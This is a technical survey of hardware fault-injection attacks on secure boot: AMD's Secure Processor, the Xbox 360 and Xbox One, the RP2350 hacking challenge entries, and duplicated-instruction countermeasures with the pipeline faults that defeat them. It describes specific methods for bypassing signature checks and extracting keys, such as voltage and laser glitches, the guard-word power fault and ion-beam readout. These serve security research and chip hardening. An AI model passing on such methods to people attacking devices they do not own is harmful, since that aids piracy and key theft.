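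Buhren and Krachenfels sent AMD their results, code and a description of their equipment. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to comment officially on the attack. Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors still have the boot ROMs and fused secrets they were made with, whatever AMD has changed in later designs.

For future chips, Buhren and Krachenfels propose deriving the endorsement key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker could still run altered firmware, but the secrets it received would be specific to that firmware, so they couldn't be used to impersonate AMD's. But every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and customers could no longer go back to an older version.

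Preventing the fault itself is harder. AMD could authenticate the commands that set the supply voltage, but the attacker could replace the component that receives them. If AMD moved that component inside the chip, the attacker could still cause faults with electromagnetic pulses. Buhren and Krachenfels consider glitch detectors and repeated checks in software more promising.

### The Xbox 360 and its reset glitch

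Microsoft had dealt with a similar attack on its previous console, the Xbox 360. When that console starts, each bootloader computes a hash of the next one and compares it with a stored value. Free60's *Reset Glitch Hack*, written by the people who found the attack, explains that a very short reset pulse, sent while the processor was running slowly, disturbed the program instead of resetting the processor. The comparison would then treat two different hashes as equal, and the console would start a bootloader chosen by the attacker.

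Software updates could replace some of the Xbox 360's bootloaders. PT SWARM's *Xbox 360 security in details* describes an update that split the bootloader on older models into two stages. Hackers then switched to a slower, less reliable version of the glitch, which could take several minutes to start the console. It remained the only way to modify an Xbox 360 for almost six years.

### What Microsoft built next

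Consoles often sell for less than they cost to make, and the manufacturer earns the money back on games, so a cheap way to play pirated copies threatens the whole business. Tony Chen, who worked on the Xbox One's security, explained the design in a 2019 talk. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which reports on the talk, Microsoft treated the owner as the attacker and wanted any attack to cost more than ten games, or about 600 dollars.

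The designers trusted only the main chip, because altering its circuits would cost far more than that. They assumed that an attacker could connect anything to any of its pins. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, says that the console could not trust any data it read from flash memory, the hard drive or even its working memory. Each key was available only during the start-up stage that needed it, then became inaccessible until the next restart. After decrypting a game, the console encrypted it again with a different key before writing it to working memory.

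Microsoft also expected attackers to break parts of the system and planned to replace those parts. According to the summary of Gaasedelen's talk in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the firmware, the hypervisor, the kernel and the programs above it each had separate protection, with keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run the next. Microsoft could fix a bug with an update, and its online service could check that a console had installed it. None of this applied to the security processor's boot ROM, because Microsoft could not replace it after the console was sold.

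That ROM contains only about 19 kB of executable code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls the code heavily reviewed, and mike_hearn, summarizing Gaasedelen's talk on a forum, states that it has no bugs at all. Without a proof, that claim is a judgement, not an established fact, but the attack did not require a bug in the code.

The ROM also had several defences designed specifically against faults:

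- Pauses of random length made it hard to know which instruction the processor had reached. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed but second-hand account of the talk, counts 37 of them, making up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions that the ROM executes.
- Microsoft disabled the diagnostic codes that would normally show how far the start-up had got. The console also had no reset pin to glitch and no way to slow the clock, both of which had helped attackers on the Xbox 360.
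- The program kept a running hash of the steps it had completed and checked it at 13 points, so that a skipped step would stop the console.
- A memory protection unit divided the boot code into compartments. If a fault gave an attacker control of one, the hardware would still block access to the others.

The design went more than twelve years without a public break, a remarkably long time for a console. The defences surely account for much of that, but attackers may also have had less reason to try, because many Xbox One games were also available on PCs and an official developer mode let owners run their own software. This record is therefore weaker evidence of the design's strength than it would be for a device without these alternatives.

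### Two faults in one start-up

Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack, which he named Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in 2026, and news of it spread in March. He had started work in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before, according to The CyberSec Guru. At first he could see very little of what the processor was doing, so he measured changes in its power consumption. He then used a fault early in the start-up to bypass the check that kept the diagnostic codes switched off. These codes let him follow the program's progress.

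Gaasedelen then looked for a way to take control. During start-up, the ROM copies the next bootloader's header from flash memory, where an owner can write anything. A fault near the end of this copying left some of his data in the processor's registers, including the one that determines which instruction runs next. The processor then jumped to an address he had chosen, much as in the attack by Timmers and coworkers.

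This fault alone achieved little because the memory protection unit still confined the processor to one compartment. Gaasedelen therefore added an earlier fault while the ROM was setting up the compartments in a loop. The earlier fault made the processor leave the loop too soon, without switching the protection on. When the later fault redirected the processor, the processor could run the attacker's data as code, and that code could take over the highest privilege level.

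Semiconductor Engineering reports that each fault succeeds about 1% of the time, and both together about 1 time in 10,000. The combined rate is the product of the two individual rates, as it would be if the faults were independent.

The search campaigns took roughly 100,000 to several million restarts. Disabling the memory protection changed the conditions for the later fault, so he had to search for that fault's settings again. The CyberSec Guru reports that the constant rewriting wore out several of the console's flash memory chips. Once he had good settings, the attack worked within 1 to 30 minutes. At odds of 1 in 10,000, an average wait of half an hour would need five or six attempts per second, so either the equipment restarted the console very quickly or the final settings succeeded more often than that.

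Both faults happen before the ROM checks the next bootloader's signature or derives the keys for later stages. An attacker who succeeds can therefore decrypt the rest of the start-up software, change it and run it. Microsoft can't fix this with an update, for the same reason that AMD couldn't.

The attack affects only the original 2013 model. KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked* reports that Gaasedelen explicitly excluded the Xbox One S, the Xbox One X and the newer Series consoles. Microsoft had switched on glitch detectors by the end of 2014, according to The CyberSec Guru, and later models split the security work between two processor cores. Weston (2018) also listed glitch protection among the Xbox One X's features in the presentation *Hardening With Hardware*. Gaasedelen suspects that a glitch could defeat the logic that reads the detectors, but he has not shown this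 and has no plans to try.

### Breaking one chip and stealing a secret

| | AMD Secure Processor | Xbox One |
|---|---|---|
| Faults needed in one start-up | One | Two |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.13–0.20% with the best settings | About 0.01% |
| Wait for a success | 13.5–46.5 minutes on average | 1–30 minutes |
| Work beforehand | Under six hours of searching per chip | About two years of research |
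| Equipment for the finished attack | About 42 dollars | A cheap microcontroller and a few small parts |
| Hardware affected | Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Original 2013 model |
| Danger to other machines | Forged reports can expose virtual machines elsewhere | Each console needs its own attack, but decrypted software can spread |

AMD's figure for work beforehand is the time needed to apply a known method to another chip, while the Xbox figure covers inventing the method. The defences on the Xbox One clearly made that invention much slower, and two years of a skilled researcher's time cost far more than 600 dollars. But only the first attacker has to do that work. Anyone who follows a published method needs cheap parts and some skill at soldering, so attacking a design can suddenly become cheap after twelve years of being too expensive.

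An attack's danger to other machines matters more than the price of the parts it requires. An attacker who extracts an AMD endorsement key can copy it and use it anywhere, while someone who wants to run altered software on a thousand Xbox consoles has to open and glitch each one.

Although AMD gives each chip its own endorsement secret, which normally limits the damage from a theft, a stolen key still endangers cloud customers because they accept reports signed with any genuine AMD processor's key. A customer could insist on a list of approved chips, but the cloud company would have to supply it, and SEV exists so that customers don't have to trust the company's staff. A guarantee processor would have the same problem if inspectors relied on its signed reports and accepted them from any chip of the right model.

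It also matters whether an attacker can read a key or only use it. AMD's processors keep the root key for decrypting firmware inside a cryptographic circuit, and even Buhren and Krachenfels's code could only make the circuit decrypt data with the key, not read it. Gaasedelen gained the same kind of access to the cryptographic circuit in the Xbox One. Such a key stays in the compromised chip, but the attacker can copy anything the chip decrypts. The AMD endorsement secrets had no such protection, because the firmware needed to read them to compute the keys.

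mike_hearn also notes that Microsoft's online service can recognise a hacked console as a 2013 model, even if the console conceals its altered software. Microsoft could therefore impose extra checks on those consoles or stop serving them, and would lose fairly little now that the model is so old. AMD's customers had no comparable option in 2021, since refusing every affected processor would have meant giving up SEV altogether.

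## The RP2350 microcontroller and its public hacking challenge

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, published the code of the RP2350's boot ROM and paid people to attack the chip. The maker of the chip Gaasedelen spent about two years on had instead hidden as much as it could. The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a complete small computer on one chip, and costs about a dollar. It went on sale in August 2024, and within a year other companies were using it in products from secure displays to synthesisers, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*.

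### The chip's defences

The RP2350 normally loads its program from a separate flash memory chip, which the owner can rewrite or replace. When secure boot is on, the boot ROM checks the program's signature using a key whose fingerprint is in one-time programmable memory. Each bit of this memory starts as 0 and can't be changed back once it is set to 1. A company that builds the chip into a product can also use this memory to store secrets and disable debugging, which would otherwise let anyone who connects a cable halt the processor and read its memory.

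Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) describes locks that stop software from reading a 128-byte page of the one-time memory, either permanently or until the next reset. For extra protection, the chip keeps eight copies of each of the most important settings and treats a setting as on if at least three copies are 1, as Plin (2026) explains in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*. An attacker would have to corrupt six copies to turn off a setting such as "debugging disabled".

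A small circuit reads these settings at power-on, before any software runs. To catch a power failure at that moment, it also makes a guard read close to each important read, fetching a word with a known value. If the power has failed, the guard word should also come out wrong.

Four glitch detectors monitor the supply voltage and the clock for disturbances. Each contains two latches, which are one-bit storage cells, and resets the chip if their outputs differ. *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*, by the security company IOActive, explains that a glitch that flips only one latch sets off the detector immediately. A glitch that flips both would leave their outputs equal, so the designers delayed the feedback signal to one latch so that the outputs differ at the next tick. The detectors have four sensitivity levels and are off by default.

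The redundancy coprocessor is a circuit attached to the Arm processor cores. It makes checks wherever a programmer has put its special instructions into the code, and Raspberry Pi used them throughout the boot ROM:

- Sequence counters catch missing steps and steps in the wrong order.
- Stack canaries are values that the program stores on entering a function and checks on leaving it. They catch jumps into the middle of a function and some kinds of overwritten memory.
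- Other instructions check that true-or-false values and whole numbers are valid.

If any check fails, the coprocessor halts every core. It can also add a random pause to each of its instructions, similar to those in the Xbox One's boot ROM. Raspberry Pi now advises programmers not to use the pauses, because in practice they can make an attack easier to time.

### The challenge

In August 2024, at the hacker conference DEF CON, Raspberry Pi offered 10,000 dollars to the first person to retrieve a secret from the chip's one-time programmable memory within a month. Nobody did, and in September the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of December, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*.

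The secret was 128 bits long. The target chip had secure boot enabled, debugging disabled and its glitch detectors set to their highest sensitivity. Each time the chip started, a signed program locked the page that held the secret.

Raspberry Pi received four valid entries and paid the full 20,000 dollars for each. Hextree, a company it had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest. All five require possession of the chip.

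### A power fault before any software runs

Aedan Cullen attacked the guard reads. The one-time memory has its own power supply pin, and after losing power it may keep returning the last word it read. If the power drops just after a guard read, that word is the guard word. Later guard reads then appear correct, but the circuit also receives the guard word in place of every setting it reads in the meantime.

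Raspberry Pi chose 0x333333 as the guard word, which is 0011 repeated six times in binary. Two of its ones land on the settings that disable the chip's Arm and RISC-V cores, and one of its zeros lands on the setting that disables debugging. The setting that disables Arm takes precedence, so the chip starts on its RISC-V cores with debugging allowed, and the attacker can read out the secret. Keeping eight copies of each setting doesn't help, because the same wrong word replaces all of them.

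None of the other defences applied, because the glitch detectors do not monitor this power supply and the redundancy coprocessor does nothing until an Arm core runs software.

The fault occurred before the processor had executed any boot ROM instructions, so a correctness proof for the boot ROM would not have helped, even if it allowed for skipped instructions.

### Two single faults in the boot ROM

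Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to exploit a reboot command. One of the chip's reboot modes starts running code at a chosen address without checking a signature, and only software that has passed the signature check may request it. But the USB bootloader, which loads programs over a cable, accepts ordinary reboot commands from anyone. Code hardened against faults checks each command and passes it to a shared routine, which does not itself check that the requested mode is safe.

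Muench loaded unsigned code into the chip's working memory and then sent an ordinary reboot command. After the hardened code had finished its checks, a glitch in the shared routine skipped one of two critical instructions, so the chip rebooted in the unsafe mode and ran the unsigned code.

The glitch detectors should have caught this fault. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by the attackers, describes how they got past the detectors and the chip's other countermeasures. The detectors' calibration suited the chip's usual 150 MHz clock, but Muench and colleagues found by experiment that the USB bootloader runs on a slower one. Muench took several months to find and exploit the weakness.

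Kévin Courdesses attacked the signature check with a laser. The boot ROM copies the program into working memory, computes a hash of it and checks the signature against that hash. Keysight's *Security Highlight* explains that the fault stopped the processor from loading the program's address into a register just before the hash. The register still held an older address, which pointed to the external flash memory. Courdesses supplied a genuine signed program there, which passed the check, and the chip then ran the unsigned program in its working memory.

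The signature check worked correctly but checked the wrong program. The sequence counters presumably also stayed correct, since every step ran in order. The glitch detectors did not trigger because the laser disturbed only a tiny part of the chip. Courdesses had ground away part of the package to expose the back of the silicon.

Both attacks fit the instruction-skip model. An attempt to prove that the boot ROM tolerates one skipped instruction would have failed at these two places and revealed the weaknesses, provided that the proof covered the shared reboot routine as well as the hardened code. A manual search is likely to miss such places because they depend on how the compiler arranged the instructions. Keysight's evaluators report that simulating even 20 lines of C can reveal about 20 exploitable faults, many of them more complicated than a skip.

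### The same fault twice

Before the USB bootloader starts, the boot ROM locks the pages of one-time programmable memory that a user may not read. It calculates each page's lock value twice and stops if the results differ. Thomas Roth and the team at Hextree disturbed both calculations with electromagnetic pulses, which moved the four lock bits from one end of a 32-bit word to the other. The results still matched, but the locking circuit ignores bits at that end, so the page stayed readable.

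Comparing two results catches a fault only if the results differ, and repeating the same disturbance in the same calculation can produce the same wrong answer twice. Like the Xbox One attack, this attack was feasible even though it needed two faults in one run. Raspberry Pi says the pulses cause the double fault with reasonable reliability.

The four glitch detectors measure conditions only at their own locations, and the pulses acted elsewhere on the chip. Hextree also found that measurements taken outside the chip could reveal the random pauses, so the pauses gave less protection than they seemed to.

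### Reading the memory with an ion beam

IOActive's entry used invasive readout, not fault injection. The chip no longer works by the time of the readout, so the attack does not make it compute a wrong result.

The one-time memory consists of antifuses. Each cell has a very thin insulating layer, and programming the cell to 1 uses a high voltage to punch a permanent hole in that layer. Manufacturers had long described this kind of memory as practically impossible to read by physical means. In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) removed the metal wiring above the cells and scanned them with a focused beam of positive ions. A programmed cell's contact looks bright because the charge escapes through the hole, while an unprogrammed cell's contact looks dark because the charge builds up.

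Two neighbouring cells share each contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of them is 1. If the bits 1010 lie beside 0000, the image shows 1010 and the attacker has the data. This usually happens when a key occupies half of an otherwise blank page. A programmer can hide the key by storing its complement in the other half. The bits 1010 would then lie beside 0101, and the image would show all 1s, whatever the key. Zonenberg and colleagues expect that an attacker could defeat this protection by using the ion beam to disable one cell of each pair, but they had not tested it.

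Page locks, glitch detectors and secure boot depend on a working chip, so they do not prevent this attack. A protective metal mesh over the chip would help little, because the attacker removes the layers above the memory. Zonenberg and colleagues advise chip designers to encrypt the memory's contents with circuitry outside it, so that an attacker would have to reverse engineer that circuitry too. Raspberry Pi recommends giving each device its own key, which limits the loss to one device.

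### What the attacks cost

The costs below come from Keysight and from Zonenberg and colleagues, except for the electromagnetic equipment, where we use a general range from Liu and colleagues. The last column covers A4, which Raspberry Pi released in July 2025 as a corrected version of the chip.

| Attack | Cost | Corrected in A4? |
|---|---|---|
| Power fault in the one-time memory | Well under 1,000 dollars | Yes, in the circuitry around the memory |
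| Skipped instruction during a reboot | Inexpensive voltage equipment | Yes, in the boot ROM |
| Laser fault before the hash | Under 1,000 euros | Yes, in the boot ROM |
| Double electromagnetic fault | Typically 4,000 to over 10,000 dollars | Yes, in the boot ROM |
| Ion-beam readout | 200 dollars an hour, or 400–600 with an operator | No |

The ion-beam attack needs one to two weeks of preparation on practice chips, then one to two days for each target. An attacker may ruin some of the targets, so they would want spares. At $600 an hour, two eight-hour days come to $9,600, which is affordable if the key protects a valuable product.

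Keysight also points out that someone could package a voltage attack as a modchip, a small add-on circuit that injects the faults automatically. Buyers would not need the skill that went into the original attack, and modchips typically sell for under 100 dollars.

### What glitch detectors miss

The detectors do work well against the attack they were designed for. IOActive tested them by glitching the main supply voltage while the chip ran a simple loop, and counted how often a glitch disrupted the loop without setting off a detector. At the two lowest sensitivity levels, the detectors never responded and up to 14% of glitches succeeded. Almost 7% succeeded at the next level, and only about 1 in 625,000 at the highest.

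A patient owner could still succeed at this rate under ideal conditions. IOActive's equipment made about 30 attempts per second, so the average wait was under six hours. If each attempt required a three-second restart, as in the attack on AMD's processors, the average wait at the same odds would be about 22 days. The odds would probably also be lower on a real target, because the test loop executed its vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles and a real program might execute it only once. IOActive estimates that an attack on a program with further defences could take several months. An attacker still loses little by being detected, because the detectors only reset the chip.

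The RP2350 attacks avoided the detectors by using a power supply they don't monitor, a clock speed at which they work less well, or a fault too local to reach them. Raspberry Pi acknowledges that the detectors become less effective at lower clock speeds. This may be because a signal delayed by a glitch can still arrive before the next clock tick. The weakness matters because a chip often runs slowly while it starts, when the boot ROM makes its most important checks.

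More detectors would help against local faults. He and colleagues designed a monitor small enough to place all over a chip. It contains a chain of logic gates whose delay it adjusts to match the length of a normal clock pulse. A clock glitch changes the pulse length, and a voltage drop changes the chain's delay. Either mismatch raises an alarm within the same clock cycle. To escape detection, an attacker would have to change both by the same amount, but then the circuit would still have enough time and no timing fault would occur.

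He and colleagues built ten monitors into each test chip and tested 50 chips. A pair of monitors detected all twelve kinds of clock glitch the team tried. Monitors also detected voltage glitches, radio interference on the supply, and sudden heating and cooling. The designer has to choose how large a mismatch to tolerate, since real clocks vary slightly. With this tolerance set too wide, the monitors could no longer distinguish eight of the twelve kinds of glitch from normal variation.

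Each monitor takes up 1,500 square micrometres in a 65-nanometre process. The RP2350's silicon measures about 5.5 square millimetres, so a hundred monitors would occupy less than 3% of it. If spread evenly, they would be about a quarter of a millimetre apart, and several would lie within the millimetre-scale region that an electromagnetic pulse disturbs. The chip's four actual detectors would be more than a millimetre apart if spread evenly.

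The researchers did not have the equipment to test their monitors against electromagnetic pulses, though they expect the effect to resemble that of a voltage glitch. The monitors are not meant to stop lasers, which can flip a stored bit without slowing any signal.

### The corrected chip and another laser

The A4 version has a new boot ROM with further defences against faults. Raspberry Pi made all the changes in the chip's wiring layers, without redesigning the transistors. It stopped making the original version and withdrew the remaining stock. Chips already in products keep their old boot ROM. Their owners can block the two attacks that go through the USB bootloader by permanently switching off certain functions, but Raspberry Pi offered no such remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's attack.

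In November 2026, Plin published a successful laser attack on an A4 chip with its glitch detectors set to maximum sensitivity. The attack targeted a register that can turn debugging back on while the chip is running. This register overrides all eight copies of the setting that disables debugging, which are stored in the chip's one-time memory.

Plin first had to find the register. Transistors emit a little infrared light when they switch, so Plin ran a program that switched chosen bits of the register on and off, and photographed the chip through its back. Subtracting images for different bits removed most of the light from other circuits. Each of the five comparisons took about eleven hours, but together they narrowed the search to 0.006% of the chip's logic area. Plin scanned that area with a laser and found two spots, 1.7 micrometres apart, where a pulse could turn on the bits needed to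 debug one of the two cores. A lock that prevents software from changing these bits did not stop the laser from changing them.

Debugging alone did not reveal the secret, because the signed program had locked the page that held it during start-up. Plin used the chip's rescue mode, which resets the chip and leaves it waiting without running that program. The reset also turned debugging off again, so Plin repeated the laser attack and then read the secret from the unlocked page. The attack did not need precise timing, because the chip waits indefinitely in rescue mode. Once Plin had calibrated the equipment, restoring debugging took as little as five seconds.

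The equipment cost about 250,000 dollars, and Plin tested only one chip. Still, the attack would work even against a flawless boot ROM. Plin recommends extending redundancy from the stored setting to the register that finally grants access. Changing the signed program would not be enough, since that program does not run in rescue mode.

### The case for public testing

According to IOActive, two independent companies tested the RP2350's secure boot and glitch detectors for months before its release. But the public hacking challenge produced four successful attacks in under five months, which earned 80,000 dollars in prizes. IOActive's evaluator still considers the chip possibly one of the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on sale. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the glitch detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack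 costs. It then corrected most of the weaknesses within a year of the chip's release.

Publishing the attacks also helps people who want to break chips already in use. Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, conceded this in reply to a reader and added that the best policy may change as the number of vulnerable chips in use grows. Publishing does the least harm early in a product's life, when few devices depend on it and a correction reaches the largest share of future buyers. The case for publishing is weaker when millions of people rely on a chip whose boot ROM nobody can replace.

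A contest without a winner is also poor evidence that a chip is secure. If Raspberry Pi had ended the first contest after the original month, it could have advertised the RP2350 as unbroken. The company has since run a second contest, for extracting the key from its encryption code by measuring power consumption and similar signals. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the company made the target easier by removing the random variations that obscure such measurements, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. A prize of 20,000 dollars would not pay for equipment like Plin's, so it mainly attracts people who can work cheaply or already have a laboratory.

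## Duplicated instructions: a proved defence and the faults outside its model

Muench and Courdesses each broke the RP2350 by making it skip one instruction that its programmers had not protected well enough. Programmers who protect every instruction don't have to guess which one an attacker will choose. In 2013, Moro and colleagues proposed a way to protect every instruction in software and proved that it works against single skips. They describe it in full in *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks*.

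### Running an instruction twice

An older defence runs a whole calculation, such as an encryption, twice and compares the results. An attacker who has learned to time one fault can often repeat it in the second run, much as Hextree did with the RP2350's page locks. Moro and colleagues instead put the two copies of each instruction side by side. Causing two faults a few clock cycles apart takes much more expensive equipment and very precise timing, so they did not consider it a realistic threat.

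Their method works directly for idempotent instructions, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times. For example, an instruction that adds registers 1 and 2 and puts the sum in register 3 is idempotent. If a program contains two copies in a row and the processor skips one, the other still produces the sum. The program carries on with the correct value, so it needs no comparison and raises no alarm.

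Branches can be idempotent too. In the simplified VerifyPIN routine, line 5 jumps to the exit if the PINs differ. If a second copy of line 5 came directly after it, the routine would reject a wrong PIN even if a glitch removed one copy. But a programmer can't simply duplicate line 3, which subtracts 1 from *tries*, because each guess would then use up two tries.

### Instructions that overwrite their own input

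Line 3 causes trouble because it reads and writes the same value. For such instructions, Moro and colleagues first copy the input somewhere else. They give the example of `add r1, r1, r3`, which adds the contents of register r3 to r1. If r1 starts at 5 and r3 at 3, running this once gives 8, but running it twice gives 11. The replacement is:

```
mov rx, r1
mov rx, r1
add r1, rx, r3
add r1, rx, r3
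```

Here rx is any register whose contents the program no longer needs. If the processor skips one `mov`, the other still copies 5 into rx. If it skips one `add`, the other still puts 8 in r1. The replacement is 6 to 10 bytes longer than the original instruction.

Some instructions need more than a second copy. A subroutine call stores a return address and jumps to the subroutine, which later returns to the instruction after the call. If that instruction were a second copy of the call, the subroutine would run twice. The replacement therefore stores the return address first, doing each step twice, and then makes an ordinary jump, which is also duplicated. The largest replacement is for an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a 64-bit total. It needs 14 instructions and four spare registers.

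Moro and colleagues worked through all 151 instructions of Thumb-2, an instruction set that many small ARM processors use. They found no replacement for instructions that control coprocessors or synchronise with external systems. Instructions that both read and set the flags, such as an addition that includes a carry from the previous one, have a replacement only if the program doesn't use the new flags afterwards. Where there is no replacement, they recommend stopping the compiler from using the instruction or detecting faults in some other way. They could replace every instruction in the encryption and hashing programs they tested.

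### What the model checker proved

A model checker is a program that examines every state a finite system can reach. Moro and colleagues used one called Vis and gave it a model of each original instruction and a model of its replacement. A state consists of the values of the relevant registers and flags, including the program counter. Both models start with the same values.

In the model of the replacement, the processor can either execute each instruction or skip it. A skip moves the program counter forward and changes nothing else. A one-bit marker records that a skip has happened and prevents another. Vis then checked three properties:

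1. The original instruction always finishes.
2. The replacement always finishes, with or without a skip.
3. When both have finished, the flags and all registers that the program still needs have the same values in both models.

For the addition above, this means that if r1 starts at a and r3 at b, then r1 ends at a + b for all a and b, whether one instruction is skipped or none. For an instruction that writes to memory, Vis only had to confirm that at least one copy ran, since writing the same value to ordinary memory again makes no difference. A write to a device's control register, however, may have an effect each time. For the addition with a carry, Vis found that the third property fails but that a weaker version, which ignores the flags, holds.

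The models used 4-bit registers, and each check took less than a second. With 16-bit registers, most checks took under a minute, but the one for multiplication took 29 hours. Vis could not handle registers wider than 24 bits, and the real ones have 32, so the proof strictly applies only to a narrower processor. Because the results were the same at every width the team tried, the difference in width seems much less serious than the choice of fault model.

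Checking each replacement separately is enough because each one leaves the processor in the state that the next expects. A program built from these replacements tolerates one skip in each of them, which is stronger than tolerating one skip per run. LAPSE, a later method, instead reasons about a program's machine code as a whole.

### The cost in time and space

Moro and colleagues applied the method to two versions of AES, a standard encryption algorithm, and to the hash function SHA-0.

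| Program | Clock cycles before and after | Bytes of code before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AES, their own version | 9,595 → 20,503 | 490 → 1,480 |
| AES, from a benchmark collection | 9,294 → 26,618 | 3,372 → 9,776 |
| SHA-0 | 4,738 → 10,558 | 746 → 2,076 |
| Their own AES, last two rounds only | 9,595 → 11,374 | 490 → 1,874 |

Full protection made the programs 2.1 to 2.9 times slower and about three times larger. Protecting only the last two rounds of AES, where faults are most useful for finding the key, added 19% to the running time. But it produced more code than protecting everything, presumably because the protected rounds could no longer share their code with the others.

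If a programmer writes the second copies in C, the compiler may remove them as dead code. *Compilation of a Countermeasure Against Instruction-Skip Fault Attacks* therefore builds the protection into a modified version of LLVM, a widely used compiler.

Moro and colleagues wanted to make attacks much harder without requiring new hardware or any knowledge of what the program does. They succeeded against single instruction skips, but did not claim complete protection.

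### One glitch, two instructions

Most processors work on several instructions at once, so a single glitch can disturb more than one of them. This weakens the argument for putting the copies side by side, which was that an attacker would need two faults in quick succession. *Software Fault Resistance is Futile* (Schaumont, 2016) summarises attacks that use a single glitch this way, and *Analyzing the Fault Injection Sensitivity of Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Ghalaty and colleagues, 2017) describes them in full.

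They attacked LEON3, an open-source processor with a seven-stage pipeline. An instruction passes through fetch, decode, register access, execute, memory, exception and write-back, normally moving one stage per clock cycle. While the processor reads the registers for one instruction, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that.

Their main example is an earlier defence by Barenghi and coworkers, which detects faults instead of tolerating them. It loads a value twice, into registers g2 and g3, and compares the copies:

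```
LD1   g2 := value at address x
LD2   g3 := value at address x
CMP   compare g2 with g3
BNE   if they differ, go to error
```

At the level of the instruction set, loading a value twice and branching on a comparison of the copies looks safe against one fault. A fault in either load makes the copies differ, and a fault in the comparison or the branch leaves both copies correct. The table shows where the instructions are in the pipeline during the first five cycles, before any of them reaches the last two stages.

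| Instruction | Cycle 0 | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD1 | fetch | decode | register access | execute | memory |
| LD2 | – | fetch | decode | register access | execute |
| CMP | – | – | fetch | waiting | decode |
| BNE | – | – | – | – | fetch |

In cycle 0 the processor fetches LD1, and in cycle 1 it decodes LD1 while fetching LD2. In cycle 2, LD1 reads the register it needs to calculate the address while the processor fetches CMP. A glitch in this cycle made LD1 read a wrong operand, so a wrong value ended up in g2, and it also changed CMP into a right-shift instruction. The copies then differed, but the program never compared them, so BNE acted on flags left over from earlier code.

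Part of the pipeline stalls in cycle 3 because CMP has to wait for the result of LD2. A glitch in this cycle should affect both loads without affecting CMP or BNE. Yuce and colleagues hoped it would give g2 and g3 the same wrong value, but it never did, because the loads were in different stages and the fault affected them differently.

In cycle 4, LD1 receives its data from memory while the processor fetches BNE. A glitch both corrupted the data and turned BNE into an instruction that does nothing. CMP still set the flags to show a mismatch, but no branch remained to act on them.

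The glitch in cycle 4 did not affect CMP and LD2 because a stage fails only if its logic is too slow for the shortened cycle. Yuce and colleagues used simulation to estimate each stage's delay for each kind of instruction. The two slowest operations in cycle 4 are the memory access of LD1 and the fetch of BNE, so a glitch of the right strength disturbs only those two. In a separate attack on an unprotected AES program, estimates of this kind reduced the number of glitches to try from 1,280 to 81.

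Moro and colleagues' method has no comparison to disable, but it failed in a similar way. Yuce and colleagues protected a load by duplicating it and caused a glitch in cycle 1, when the first copy was in the decode stage and the second in the fetch stage. The glitch turned the first copy into an instruction that writes some of its own bits into the destination register, and the second into an addition that changes no register. Neither load took place, and the destination register contained a meaningless number.

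The proof is correct, but it assumes that at most one instruction is skipped in each replacement sequence. This glitch changed two instructions, and the first did damage instead of being skipped. As with seL4 on a glitched chip, the theorem doesn't cover this fault.

The experiment did not exactly test the original scheme. LEON3 uses the SPARC instruction set instead of Thumb-2, it ran on a programmable chip, and the test program signalled when to inject the fault. But the ARM Cortex-M3, which Moro and colleagues used in their own tests, also has a pipeline, with three stages, so neighbouring instructions overlap there too.

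Copies of an instruction that are close together are hard to hit with two separate glitches but easier to hit with one. Moving them far enough apart that they are never in the pipeline together would prevent a single glitch from hitting both, but would give the attacker more time to prepare a second one.

A fault that hits only one instruction can still be outside the proof if it replaces the instruction instead of removing it. Goubet, Heydemann and colleagues report in *Efficient Design and Evaluation of Countermeasures against Fault Attacks using Formal Verification* that Moro's own doctoral thesis found that a significant share of electromagnetic faults behave like replacements. If a fault turns the first of two copies into an instruction that writes a wrong value to the same register, the second copy overwrites that value with the correct one, but the wrong value remains if the fault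 hits the second copy.

Goubet and colleagues built a tool that looks for such weaknesses. It turns the original code, the protected code and the permitted faults into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a fault that makes the results differ without detection. Any solution is a possible attack, and if there is none, the protected code is safe under that fault model. Beyond skips, their model lets a fault replace an instruction with one that changes a register, but not with one that writes to memory or jumps.

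### Registers that software cannot see

The hidden registers between pipeline stages hold each instruction's intermediate results and control signals. Laurent, Beroulle and colleagues simulated a five-stage RISC-V processor and flipped single bits in these registers (*Cross-layer analysis of software fault models and countermeasures against hardware fault attacks*, 2019).

One of their attacks uses forwarding, a common way for processors to save time. When an instruction needs a result that the previous instruction hasn't yet written to its register, the processor passes the result directly from one pipeline stage to another. A flipped control bit can make the processor forward a result when it shouldn't.

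Suppose a program replaces a0 with a0 XOR a1. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. With the protection of Moro and colleagues, the code becomes:

```
mov t0, a0
mov t0, a0
xor a0, t0, a1
xor a0, t0, a1
```

If a0 is 12 and a1 is 10, both XORs should give 6. The fault makes the last instruction use the previous result, 6, instead of t0. Since 6 XOR 10 is 12, a0 ends up with its original value. The processor runs all four instructions, but the outcome is the same as if the unprotected program had skipped its XOR. Laurent and colleagues agree that the proof holds for direct skips.

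They also defeated several defences that detect or correct errors:

- When a program loads a value twice and compares the copies, a fault can stop the second copy from reaching its register. Forwarding still delivers the correct value to the comparison, so the check passes while the register keeps its old contents.
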